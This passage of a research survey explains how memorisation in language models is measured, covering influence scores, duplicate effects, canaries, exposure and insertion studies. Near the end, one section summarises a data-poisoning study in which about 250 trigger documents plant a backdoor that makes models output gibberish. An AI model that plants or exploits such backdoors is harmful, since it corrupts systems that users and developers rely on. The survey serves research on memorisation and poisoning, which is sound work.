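The groups of models are the same as before, and only the test text changes. Counterfactual memorisation is the special case in which $x'$ is $x$ itself. In the table of eight models, the influence of document B on document A is the mean accuracy on A among models 1, 2, 5 and 6, minus the mean among the rest. Both means are about 0.48, so there is no sign of influence, but the standard error is large (0.10) because each group mixes models that trained on A with models that did not. Held-out texts avoid this noise, since no model trained on them.

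Feldman and Zhang used influence to test the long-tail argument's prediction that memorising a rare example should help with the few test examples that resemble it. In CIFAR-100, they looked for clearly memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images, involving 888 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an influence that large.

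They then retrained without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 percentage points, of which the 888 images accounted for 2.38. The memorised images had therefore helped almost only with the test images they were paired with. Some pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, particularly those with an influence above 0.4. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar pictures from different sources.

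Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of each training article on each held-out article. In these four pairs from the news collection, influence declines as the wording becomes less similar.

| Relation between the two articles | Influence on the held-out article | Training article's own memorisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text about archaeologists in Israel | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Nearly identical reports on a book by Benedict XVI | 0.121 | 0.165 |
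| Differently worded reports of one ice hockey game | 0.067 | 0.144 |
| Reports of one turkey recall, with different details | 0.036 | 0.209 |

The two numbers for the archaeologists are equal because the models predict the same text in both cases. In the other pairs, influence falls from 73% of the training article's own score for the papal book to 17% for the turkey recall. The models had memorised much of the recall notice, including product weights and lot codes, but little of it helped them predict the other site's report.

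Below an influence of 0.02, the researchers saw no noticeable relationship between the paired articles. Searching so many pairs would be expected to produce about this much noise. If accuracy on a held-out article varies between models about as much as in the table of eight, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.005. The largest of two million values produced by chance alone would then be about five standard errors, or 0.025. An influence of 0.02 would be convincing for a pair chosen in advance, but it is weak evidence for the best match in a search of two million articles.

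An article with a high memorisation score may have little influence on the model's predictions for other articles. Among articles with scores above 0.4, the largest influence on any held-out article was markedly lower than among articles with more moderate scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these high-scoring articles are low-quality text, which a model can predict only by memorising it and which doesn't help it predict other articles. The held-out set was also much smaller than the training set, so it may not have contained any related articles.

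They also tried the method on 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the full news collection. The largest influences were about half as large as those for real held-out articles. This result is harder to interpret because it shows which documents helped the small models predict Grover's text, not which documents influenced Grover's own output.

No single training document appreciably influences a model's accuracy on a typical held-out article, but thousands of documents may together have a large effect, with each contributing too little to measure. If accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.04, this design would need about 34,000 models to reliably detect an influence of 0.001. Removing related documents together would be a more practical test.

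### Designs that need fewer models

Feldman and Zhang tried to save computation by training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but it relied on the assumption that memorisation happens in the last layer. They found only 38 training images with scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the full network. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so even the OUT models still contained what those layers had memorised.

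*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) avoids retraining by using the order of the data in a single run. Checkpoints saved before and after the model trains on a text show how much better it gets at predicting that text. Because the model improves on all text as training continues, Lesci and colleagues subtract this general improvement, measured on held-out text. Economists call the method difference-in-differences.

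Let $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ be the mean log-probability, at checkpoint $c$, of texts that the model trained on at step $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ the same for held-out texts. The estimate of memorisation is

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

Suppose the mean log-probability per token rises from −2.80 to −2.70 on a batch of training texts, and from −2.85 to −2.80 on held-out texts over the same period. The estimate is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 nats. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 0.10, because the batch was easier to begin with.

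The method adds two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the batch, its predictions of the batch would have improved as much on average as its predictions of the held-out texts. Random ordering of the data makes this plausible, but it could fail if the developers had ordered the data by subject or difficulty, since the model's general progress might then favour the later texts. The second is that a text has no effect before the model trains on it. This holds on a first pass through the data but not on a second, and Lesci and colleagues based their main analysis on the first pass.

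When applied to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the method showed that larger models memorised more just after training on a batch. Memorisation was also stronger when the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was higher. Much of it then faded, and the remainder levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the pass through the training data, the models had memorised the most recent texts best. The pattern of memorisation in the 12-billion-weight model had a correlation of 0.80 with that in the 410-million-weight model, but only 0.24 with that in the smallest, so moderately small models were a useful guide to the largest.

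These estimates describe one particular model, whereas averages over hundreds of runs describe what a training procedure tends to produce. But these estimates apply only to groups of texts that the model trained on at about the same time. For a single text, researchers can't separate the effect of training on it from how its own trend happened to differ from the average. A researcher studying one rare document therefore still needs models trained without it.

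*TRAP*, from September 2026, reduces the number of models to two, a target model and a reference model, each trained on one random half of the data. A text's score is its average per-token log-probability under the target model minus its average under the reference model. Patterns that can be learned from either half raise both averages, so their effect on the score cancels.

The score is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorisation for training subsets half the size of the dataset, provided that both models were trained with the same procedure, including the learning rate and stopping point. A single pair of models gives no standard error for an individual text. Scoring both halves, with each model as the other's reference, cancels any overall difference in quality between the two runs.

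*TRAP* shows why models are especially likely to memorise rare material during fine-tuning. The researchers put random four-digit numbers, which no other text could help predict, in a small share of 2,000 invented job applications. They stopped training when the loss on held-out data was lowest. The rarer these applications were, the more strongly the model had memorised their numbers. At a share of 1%, it memorised them far more than when it trained on the same few applications alone. The ordinary applications kept the held-out loss improving for several more epochs, which gave the model more chances to memorise the rare ones.

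Another experiment varied whether models could work out the secret. An unstated rule determined each applicant's number from six details in the application. When the rule was easy, models learned it within a few epochs and had memorised almost nothing at the stopping point. When the rule was too hard to learn, models memorised which number belonged to which applicant.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the finished model. They divide the probability of a continuation after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. Across their 50 sequences, the logarithm of this ratio correlated at 0.71 with the leave-one-out scores. The measure assumes that a continuation the model did not memorise will also be likely after other openings. This does not hold for the enzyme sentence, because "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase"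 is very unlikely after a random opening. Its ratio would be high even though a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the sentence could already complete it.

### From 60 epochs to one

The most obvious difference between the 400-model experiments and the training of current models is the number of epochs. Large training runs commonly go through most of their data once, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 60 epochs so that small models would fit their subsets well enough to study. Accuracy on held-out text began to fall at around epoch 5. From then on, the OUT models got worse at predicting documents they hadn't seen, which added to every document's score.

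*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that avoids this problem. It compares a model's loss on a text with the lowest loss on that text at any epoch of training without it. The score, which the paper calls contextual memorisation, can never exceed the counterfactual score.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show how faint the signal is after one epoch. They trained over 4,000 models on random subsets of web text, then used the models trained with a given text (IN) and without it (OUT) to guess whether a further model had trained on that text. They measured success by the chance that a text from the training set gets a higher score than one from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With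 a single epoch and the usual amount of data for each model's size, success stayed below 0.7 for every size from 10 million to 1 billion weights. In a ten-epoch run of a model with 140 million weights, success rose from 0.57 after the first epoch to 0.80 after the tenth.

After one epoch, many verdicts on individual texts also changed with the order of the data or the particular model tested. A detectable difference also did not mean that the model could reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts that the method most confidently placed in the training set, 713 were in it, but extracting even the easiest of those with 90% confidence would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

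Tests on small models may also understate memorisation in larger ones, though this depends on how the data grow with the model. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks exposed the training texts of larger models more readily when all sizes trained on the same data. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, this pattern disappeared, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, which may be why Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation clearly increased with size.

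The influence results are also limited because Zhang and colleagues could usually explain a strong influence by overlapping wording. They suspect that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no phrases, and suggest testing this with versions of a Wikipedia article written years apart. Per-token accuracy may also have missed some influence of this kind, since it changes only when the model's top prediction does.

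## Near-duplicates and reconstructed text: two wrong verdicts

When a retrained model predicts a removed document as well as the original model did, researchers may conclude that the original never memorised it. They would be wrong if copies of the document stayed in the training data and the retrained model memorised the text from them. Researchers make the opposite mistake when they conclude that a model memorised a text because it reproduces the text word for word, even though it could have predicted the same words from general regularities.

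### How copies hide each other's effects

Suppose a collection contains $k$ identical copies of a text, and a model can recall the text if its training subset includes at least one of them. Each document enters a subset with probability $r$. The IN models for a given copy always recall the text. The OUT models lack that copy, but they fail only if the other $k-1$ copies are missing too, which happens with probability $(1-r)^{k-1}$. The copy's memorisation score is therefore

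$$1 - \big[1-(1-r)^{k-1}\big] = (1-r)^{k-1}$$

| Copies of the text | Score at $r = 0.25$ | Score at $r = 0.5$ | Score at $r = 0.7$ | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.004 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0 |

A model trained on the full collection recalls the text in every row. If a text has twenty copies and $r = 0.25$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, only about one of its 300 OUT models would fail to recall it, so the score would be close to zero. Duplicated text is even harder to detect with Feldman and Zhang's larger subsets, at $r = 0.7$.

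The scores of the individual copies do not add up to the effect of removing them all together, which is always 1. At $r = 0.25$, the scores sum to 1.58 for five copies and 0.08 for twenty.

The calculation assumes that one copy is enough, but a model often needs several exposures to recall a text. If it needs three, one copy matters only when exactly two of the others are in the subset. The score therefore rises and then falls as the number of copies grows. At $r = 0.25$, it is 0.06 for a text with three copies, 0.31 for one with nine and 0.08 for one with twenty. Leave-one-out would give 1 for a text with exactly three copies and 0 for any other number.

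### Low scores for text that models reproduce

Among their news articles with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found the expected decline, a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score. Measures that count how often a model reproduces its training text show the opposite pattern, in which text with more copies is memorised more.

The correlation of −0.39 is moderate partly because correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the calculation above predicts a steep curve. The count also leaves out copies too loose to pass the edit-similarity threshold. And because nobody assigned the duplicates at random, some of the correlation may come from differences in the kind of text that websites copy.

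Meeus and colleagues avoided this last problem by making the duplicates themselves. In the experiment with 1,000 fine-tuned models, 1,000 of the 1,500 records were unique questions and answers. The other 500 came from 100 further records, each included once with its original answer and four times with one random token of the answer replaced.

Training on a record lowered the loss on it by an average of 1.41 if the record was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. The researchers also scored the model's answer to each question against the true answer using BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short runs of words two texts share. The average was 0.07 for unique records and 0.36 for records with near-duplicates. The second figure varied widely between records (standard deviation 0.31), so the model came close to copying some answers and missed others. Still, if the records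 were ranked by memorisation score, the group that the model reproduced best would come last.

With five exact copies and $r = 0.5$, the simple calculation predicts that the score will fall to 6% of the score for a unique text. It fell to 35%. The loss probably kept improving with each further copy, whereas the calculation assumes that one copy produces the full improvement.

Meeus and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of every training record on a text, not just the text's influence on itself. For unique records, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was 1.3, because the other versions contributed nearly as much to the prediction as the record itself. The same ratio identified natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the clearest case, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on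 its own prediction, and a near-identical image had an influence of 0.6681 on that prediction.

This check works best for small groups. If twenty copies each have an influence of 0.004, none of those influences can be distinguished from noise, so the ratio of the two largest is uninformative.

### How much an altered copy counts

The simple calculation treats a document as either a copy or not, but many copies differ slightly from the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact one. They used canaries, artificial sequences inserted into training data to measure memorisation. A coin flip decided whether each 100-token canary and all its altered copies went into the data.

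After further training, the researchers measured how well the model's probabilities distinguished the canaries included in the training data from those left out. They then repeated the training with exact copies only, gradually increasing the number until they found how many gave the same result. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives $\rho$, the fraction of an exact copy that each altered copy counts for.

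| Change to the copy | $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |
| One random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover several models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the remaining rows come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. The last row is the biggest problem for anyone searching a corpus, because an n-gram search would miss the altered copy even though it counts a fifth as much as an exact copy. With a random token after every original one, the altered copy generally shares no run of even two tokens with the canary.

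Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model assembles one text from overlapping pieces of many. Overlap in wording mattered most. Copies whose replacement tokens preserved the meaning contributed only slightly more than copies with meaningless replacements.

Altered copies are also common, even in SlimPajama, a large training corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies there has, on average, about 3,000 more copies in which roughly a tenth of the tokens differ. If each counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they count as 1,800, so after deleting every exact copy, the altered copies left behind would count for more than the 1,000 removed. This estimate is rough because the value of $\rho$ comes from experiments with far fewer copies.

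### Removing the whole group

Researchers can avoid the false "not memorised" verdict by removing all the copies together. In the simple calculation, this has an effect of 1 however many copies there are. It need not require more models, because researchers can randomly draw whole groups of near-duplicates for each subset instead of individual documents. The coin flips in the canary experiment work this way.

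Deciding where the group ends is difficult. Liu and colleagues tested several boundaries in their deletion experiment. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for about 152,000 documents.

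Next, they deleted every 50-token stretch of the training data that shared a run of $n$ tokens with any of these sequences, and retrained from scratch. The survival rate of up to 40% is for $n = 50$, which deletes only exact copies. With $n = 5$, the new models completed about 1% of the sequences.

A boundary of five tokens is very wide, though. It deletes any stretch of text that shares a common phrase with one of the sequences, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Some of the drop from 40% to 1% could therefore come from losing ordinary text that helped the model predict the sequences. No single boundary avoids both problems, so measuring the effect at several boundaries, from exact copies outwards, is more informative than choosing one.

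The right boundary may also depend on the size of the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning but different wording, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. This need not conflict with Shilov and colleagues' finding that wording matters most, since they studied fairly small models. But a group defined by wording could be complete for a small model and miss many documents that act as duplicates for a larger one.

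### Reproducing a text without having stored it

The easiest way to find out whether a model could have produced a text without training on it is to test a checkpoint saved before the text first occurred in training, as Huang and colleagues did for the enzyme sentence. This requires public training data, a known data order and regularly saved checkpoints, which few models have.

If the checkpoint completes the text, it may have memorised the wording from near-duplicates earlier in training. According to Stanford AI Lab, the researchers counted the enzyme sentence with an exact-sequence search, which would have missed a page that listed the same blood tests with different punctuation. Near-duplicates are common in the training corpus, the Pile. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of the Pile's repeated sequences also had a version that differed in at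 most four tokens. To show that a model built a text from general regularities, a researcher therefore has to search the earlier training data for near-duplicates as well as exact copies.

The same ambiguity arises when a model still completes a text that was deleted from its training data. Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few sequences that their models still completed, searched the training data for similar texts, and found near-duplicates of every sequence.

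The sequences that survived exact deletion included famous quotations, which a model must have learned from somewhere. Those that survived the stricter five-token filter were more often patterns that a model can continue by rule, such as counting in Roman numerals. GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar size trained on different data, could complete a larger share of these survivors, and so could a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection. This supports the idea that most of the remaining completions were reconstruction. However, the researchers found only simple patterns of this kind and no case of a model composing an unusual text on its own.

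In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment while retraining OLMo 2 1B. They ran nine other experiments in the same training run and checked that none of these put the deleted sequences back. The new model completed 74.4% of 1,000 deleted sequences. Many of the texts the original model could complete were software licences and other standard text, such as an advertisement for a family history website. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, which probably explains why the figure is so much higher than 40%.

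Deletion also had a smaller effect than the 74.4% suggests, because some of the missing quarter of completions is ordinary variation between checkpoints. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose sequences that the original model could complete at one particular checkpoint. At other checkpoints, the original model completed fewer of them, although it had trained on them all.

Liu and colleagues also showed how far the two problems can overlap. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a newspaper article, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens in every version with random ones, choosing different positions each time. After brief fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion weights completed the original text word for word. When they instead split a text into separate pieces of 25 tokens, the models mostly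 failed.

Someone who searched for long matching runs would conclude that the model had never trained on the completed text. That would be true of the exact string, but the damaged versions together contained every word of it in order. The model had memorised the article from these fragments rather than working it out from general knowledge of English.

### Two proposed corrections

Tiwari and colleagues' prior-aware measure and the contextual measure from *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* are both meant to separate stored text from text a model would produce anyway, but they use different baselines.

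Tiwari and colleagues split a text into an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$. They count the text as memorised if it meets two conditions:

$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

Here $P(s)$ is the continuation's average probability after random openings. The first condition requires the model to have a realistic chance of producing the text. For continuations of 50 tokens, the researchers set $m$ to 0.0001, or one success in 10,000 attempts on average. The second condition is a threshold on the ratio that they compared with leave-one-out scores. For each model, they set $n$ to the average ratio for continuations known to be easy to predict, so the verdict depends partly on which easy examples they chose.

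In the largest models of two open families, LLaMA and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the texts that met the first condition failed the second. Many of these ended in well-known names, such as "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which had a ratio of 3. By contrast, "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. The measure also classified about 40% of 1,000 texts as common, even though each occurs only once in the Pile.

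*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* defines the contextual score as

$$\frac{L^{*}_{\text{OUT}} - L_{\text{IN}}}{L^{*}_{\text{OUT}}}$$

where $L_{\text{IN}}$ is the loss on the text after training with it, and $L^{*}_{\text{OUT}}$ is the lowest loss on it at any epoch of training without it. The text counts as memorised only if $L_{\text{IN}}$ is the lower of the two.

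Suppose a model trained without the text has a loss on it that falls to 1.6 at epoch 5, then rises to 2.4 by epoch 20 because the model overfits to other documents. A model trained with the text has a loss of 1.2 at epoch 20. Comparing the two models at epoch 20 gives a relative improvement of (2.4 − 1.2)/2.4, or 0.50. The contextual score uses the first model's loss at epoch 5 instead, which excludes the increase caused by overfitting and gives (1.6 − 1.2)/1.6, or 0.25.

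The choice of measure can reverse the order in which texts appear to be memorised. In one experiment, researchers trained an open model with 7 billion weights on strings from an artificial language with known grammar rules. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed value, the model memorised the most frequent of three test strings first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. Under the contextual measure, it memorised the rarest first. The frequent string shared more of its grammar rules with other strings, so a model trained without it could already predict it well, and the model trained on it had to do better than that before the string counted as memorised.

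The two corrections disagree about a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. Given the numbers up to 500, the model continues with 501, 502 and so on, almost with certainty. Like the enzyme sentence, this continuation is extremely unlikely after a random opening, so its ratio is enormous and the prior-aware measure counts the text as memorised. Raising the threshold $n$ does not solve the problem. The model gives the continuation a probability close to 1 after its own opening, so a truly memorised passage that is equally rare after random openings could not have a higher ratio. The contextual measure gets this case right, since a model trained without that particular list would still know how to count. (The difference between the losses is a safer guide here than the score, which becomes unstable when both losses are close to zero.)

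A software licence with many slightly different versions should produce the opposite disagreement. Models trained without one version can still learn its wording from the others, so their lowest loss on that version will be close to zero and the contextual measure will not count it as memorised. The prior-aware measure would probably count it as memorised, because few random openings lead into the middle of a licence. In the artificial-language experiment, the comparison model trained without any exact copy of the test string, but removing exact copies leaves any variants in the data.

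The table shows the expected verdicts for these two texts. A model can produce the list of numbers without storing it, but it has to store the licence's wording to reproduce it.

| Test | List of numbers memorised? | Licence memorised? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the text exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Performance drops when one document is removed | No | No |
| Contextual memorisation | No | No |
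| Prior-aware memorisation | Yes | Probably yes |
| Performance drops when all near-duplicates are removed | No | Yes |

Only the last test gives the right verdict in both cases, and only if the researcher defines "near-duplicate" suitably. If the researcher counted every ascending list of numbers as a near-duplicate, the retrained model might never learn to count. It would then fail on the list, and the result would wrongly suggest that the original model had memorised it.

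## Inserting a passage and following it through training

A removal experiment depends on finding every copy of the removed text. Insertion avoids most of this difficulty, because the researcher writes a new passage, or takes one published after the training data were collected, and chooses how many copies the model trains on and when. The researcher can test the model just before it trains on each copy and at any time afterwards.

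Insertion also lets researchers choose at random which texts go into the training data. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reviewed methods for telling whether a language model had trained on a given text. Most recent studies had tested these methods by comparing texts that were probably in the training data with texts from after the model's cutoff date, and reported success rates of up to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. But a simple word-counting classifier that never used the language model often did better. The newer texts differed in vocabulary, so nobody could tell how much of the reported success came from memorisation. Choosing the inserted texts at random removes this problem.

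### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed the canary method in *The Secret Sharer* to test whether text-completion models reveal secrets from their training data, such as credit card numbers. Their canaries were artificial secrets with a fixed format and a random part. One was "The random number is 281265017", which has nine random digits and so is one of a billion possible versions.

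They added this canary to 5 megabytes of financial news, trained a small network on the result and computed the probability of all billion versions. The inserted version came first. The runner-up, which differed from it in one digit, was about 15 times less likely. The canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible versions. With rank 1 out of a billion, the exposure is 29.9, the maximum for this format. If the canary had come 1,000th, its exposure would have been 19.9. Each additional point halves the rank, and so halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs to find the secret.

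Measuring exposure doesn't require a second model, because the control group is the set of canary versions that the researchers could have inserted but didn't. In a model trained without the canary, a randomly chosen number is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure is at least $e$ with probability $2^{-e}$. An exposure of 1 or more would occur by chance half the time, but an exposure of 10 or more would occur only about one time in a thousand.

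Exposure can also detect memorisation that doesn't show in the output. For example, the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary begins with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an October 2026 study of fine-tuned models, still uses exposure for this reason, but notes that scores for different formats are not comparable because they depend on the set of candidates. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the method beyond text, to models that predict people's movements.

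When Carlini and colleagues followed one canary through training, its exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch that contained it, then fluctuated and tended to fall until the next epoch. It was 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. The amount of other training data seemed to matter a lot. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary inserted four times. Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences, and a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10.

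A canary made of random digits is a clean test of memorisation because nothing else in the training data helps a model predict those digits. The test is also narrow, since most text that people care about is partly predictable.

### Fluent and shuffled passages

Huang and colleagues inserted ordinary and shuffled prose into training data to test how much a passage's predictability affected the model's ability to reproduce it. They took 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after the Pile was compiled, and made a second set by shuffling the tokens within each passage, which kept the vocabulary but removed almost all predictable structure. Starting from a Pythia checkpoint, they continued training once on the original data and once on the same data with passages inserted at regular intervals. They prompted the model with many pieces of each passage and recorded the longest stretch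 it reproduced exactly.

In the first experiment, a passage appeared only once, at the start of a 200-step run. The effect peaked 25 to 100 steps later, probably because the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, spreads each example's influence over several steps. Even at the peak, with 128 sequences per batch, the model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Models reproduced shorter stretches when the batches were larger, and Pythia's own training used batches of 1,024.

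This test may even have exaggerated the effect, because it started with a fresh optimiser and put the passage in the first batch. Huang and colleagues say a fresh optimiser gives the first few batches too much influence. They conclude that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage word for word from one exposure, and that apparent cases come from copies the search missed or from reconstruction.

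Repeated exposure worked much better, though the gain depended on the model. Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data 40 times for a model with 160 million weights and 20 times for one with 2.8 billion, starting from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. The larger model reproduced longer stretches after half as many exposures, and later checkpoints did better in both models. Shuffled passages were harder to memorise in all but one case, although later checkpoints did better on these too.

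A better model probably has less to store because it can already predict more of the passage. In one set of runs with the smaller model, a control model that had never trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the stretches that the other model had memorised. So the number of copies needed to memorise a passage depends on the model as well as the passage. After the same 20 copies, one model may be able to quote a long stretch exactly while another can quote very little.

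### Copies, corpus size and timing

Hubble lets researchers study these effects in models trained from scratch. Its eight core models cover every combination of 1 or 8 billion weights, 100 or 500 billion training tokens, and data with or without the insertions. Wei and colleagues spliced each inserted text between two ordinary documents, so that it appeared in training like any other document. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

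The researchers randomly chose how often each text appeared, so the results can be read as a dose-response curve. The table gives the probability that the largest model has a lower loss on an inserted text than on a comparable text they left out.

| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
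| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of training on an individual text is barely detectable after one copy but almost impossible to miss after 64. The number of copies at which memorisation seems to begin also depends on how it is measured. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies were enough to lower the average loss significantly, but exact reproduction showed no difference until 16.

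With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

But enlarging the corpus also spreads the copies further apart. If 16 copies are scattered at random, the average gap between them is about 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and 29 billion in the larger. The stretch of training after the last copy is, on average, as long as one of these gaps. The model trained on the larger corpus therefore has about five times as long to forget the passage, which could explain much of the dilution effect.

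The experiments on timing make this more plausible. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation in the tests. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model trained with the same copies spread over the whole run. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to what a finished model retains unless one also knows when they appeared in training.

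Putting so many texts into one run could let them affect each other's results. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three models, each with only one category of inserted text (copyright, privacy or test questions), and the results matched those of the combined model. Comparisons between texts within a model are trustworthy because the texts were randomly assigned. However, there is only one model per condition, so comparisons between models also include chance differences between runs.

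Hubble also shows that what a model learns from repetition can be tied to the exact form of the text. WinoGrande tests common sense by having the model fill a gap in a sentence. Models trained on its questions in multiple-choice form did worse on the same questions in their original form, and their scores fell further as the number of copies rose. But when Wei and colleagues inserted many paraphrases of a biography instead of identical copies, the 8-billion-weight model got better at giving the person's details from the name alone, at least when the biography was repeated many times.

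### Does a larger corpus dilute a backdoor?

A second large insertion study, from October 2025, seems to contradict Hubble on corpus size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Each inserted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

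The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the training data grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per weight. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the documents' share of the training data, the largest model should have been much harder to affect.

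Part of the explanation could be that the larger corpora were used to train larger models. Hubble's 8-billion-weight models memorised texts from fewer copies than its 1-billion-weight models did, so model size could have cancelled the effect of dilution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest models on half or double the usual amount of data. In fine-tuning experiments on a single model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also had little effect.

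A more important difference seems to be that the two studies covered different parts of the dose-response curve. In Hubble's largest model, memorisation is already close to its ceiling at 64 copies, so a fivefold change in corpus size would hardly show at 250. Dilution is visible at lower counts, where Souly and colleagues have little data. Their results place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, so it could still vary by a factor of up to 2.5 between model sizes.

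The models also had different things to learn. To memorise a biography, a model has to store details that apply to one person, whereas the backdoor is a single rule that all 250 documents demonstrate, each with a different opening and different gibberish. Ordinary text presumably never contains the trigger, so it has no examples that conflict with the rule.

The two studies agree more closely on forgetting. Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor, which made Pythia 6.9B switch from English to German, and then continued training on clean data. The backdoor gradually weakened, and how fast depended on how they had distributed the documents that planted it. In the main experiment, they spread the documents over the whole run, so the models never trained for long without seeing one.

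I would not treat the two findings as contradictory, then, but as answers about different quantities.

 Inserting trigger documents at several counts below 250, in models of one size trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens, would test this directly.

### One row in one batch

Hubble can detect the effect of a single copy by averaging over many texts. Speck and Shepard tried to measure the effect of one copy of one passage by changing a single row of text at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. They trained GPT-2, an older open design, 32 times, using the same eight seeds in each of four conditions. In the first condition, the new row contained a passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the Beatles. In the second, it contained a passage of the same length about Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who stood in with the Beatles in 1964. The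 third used random characters, and the fourth left the row unchanged, so its runs served as the twins.

To isolate what a model had learned about the pianist, they compared the pianist run's loss on the pianist passage with the loss of the drummer run that had the same seed. They did the same for the drummer passage, with the roles of the two runs reversed.

| | Pianist passage | Drummer passage |
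|---|---|---|
| Gain just before the insertion (nats per token) | 0 | 0 |
| Gain about 50 steps after it | 0.0389 | 0.0437 |
| Gain at the end of training | 0.0095 | −0.0093 |
| *p*-value at the end | 0.25 | 0.71 |
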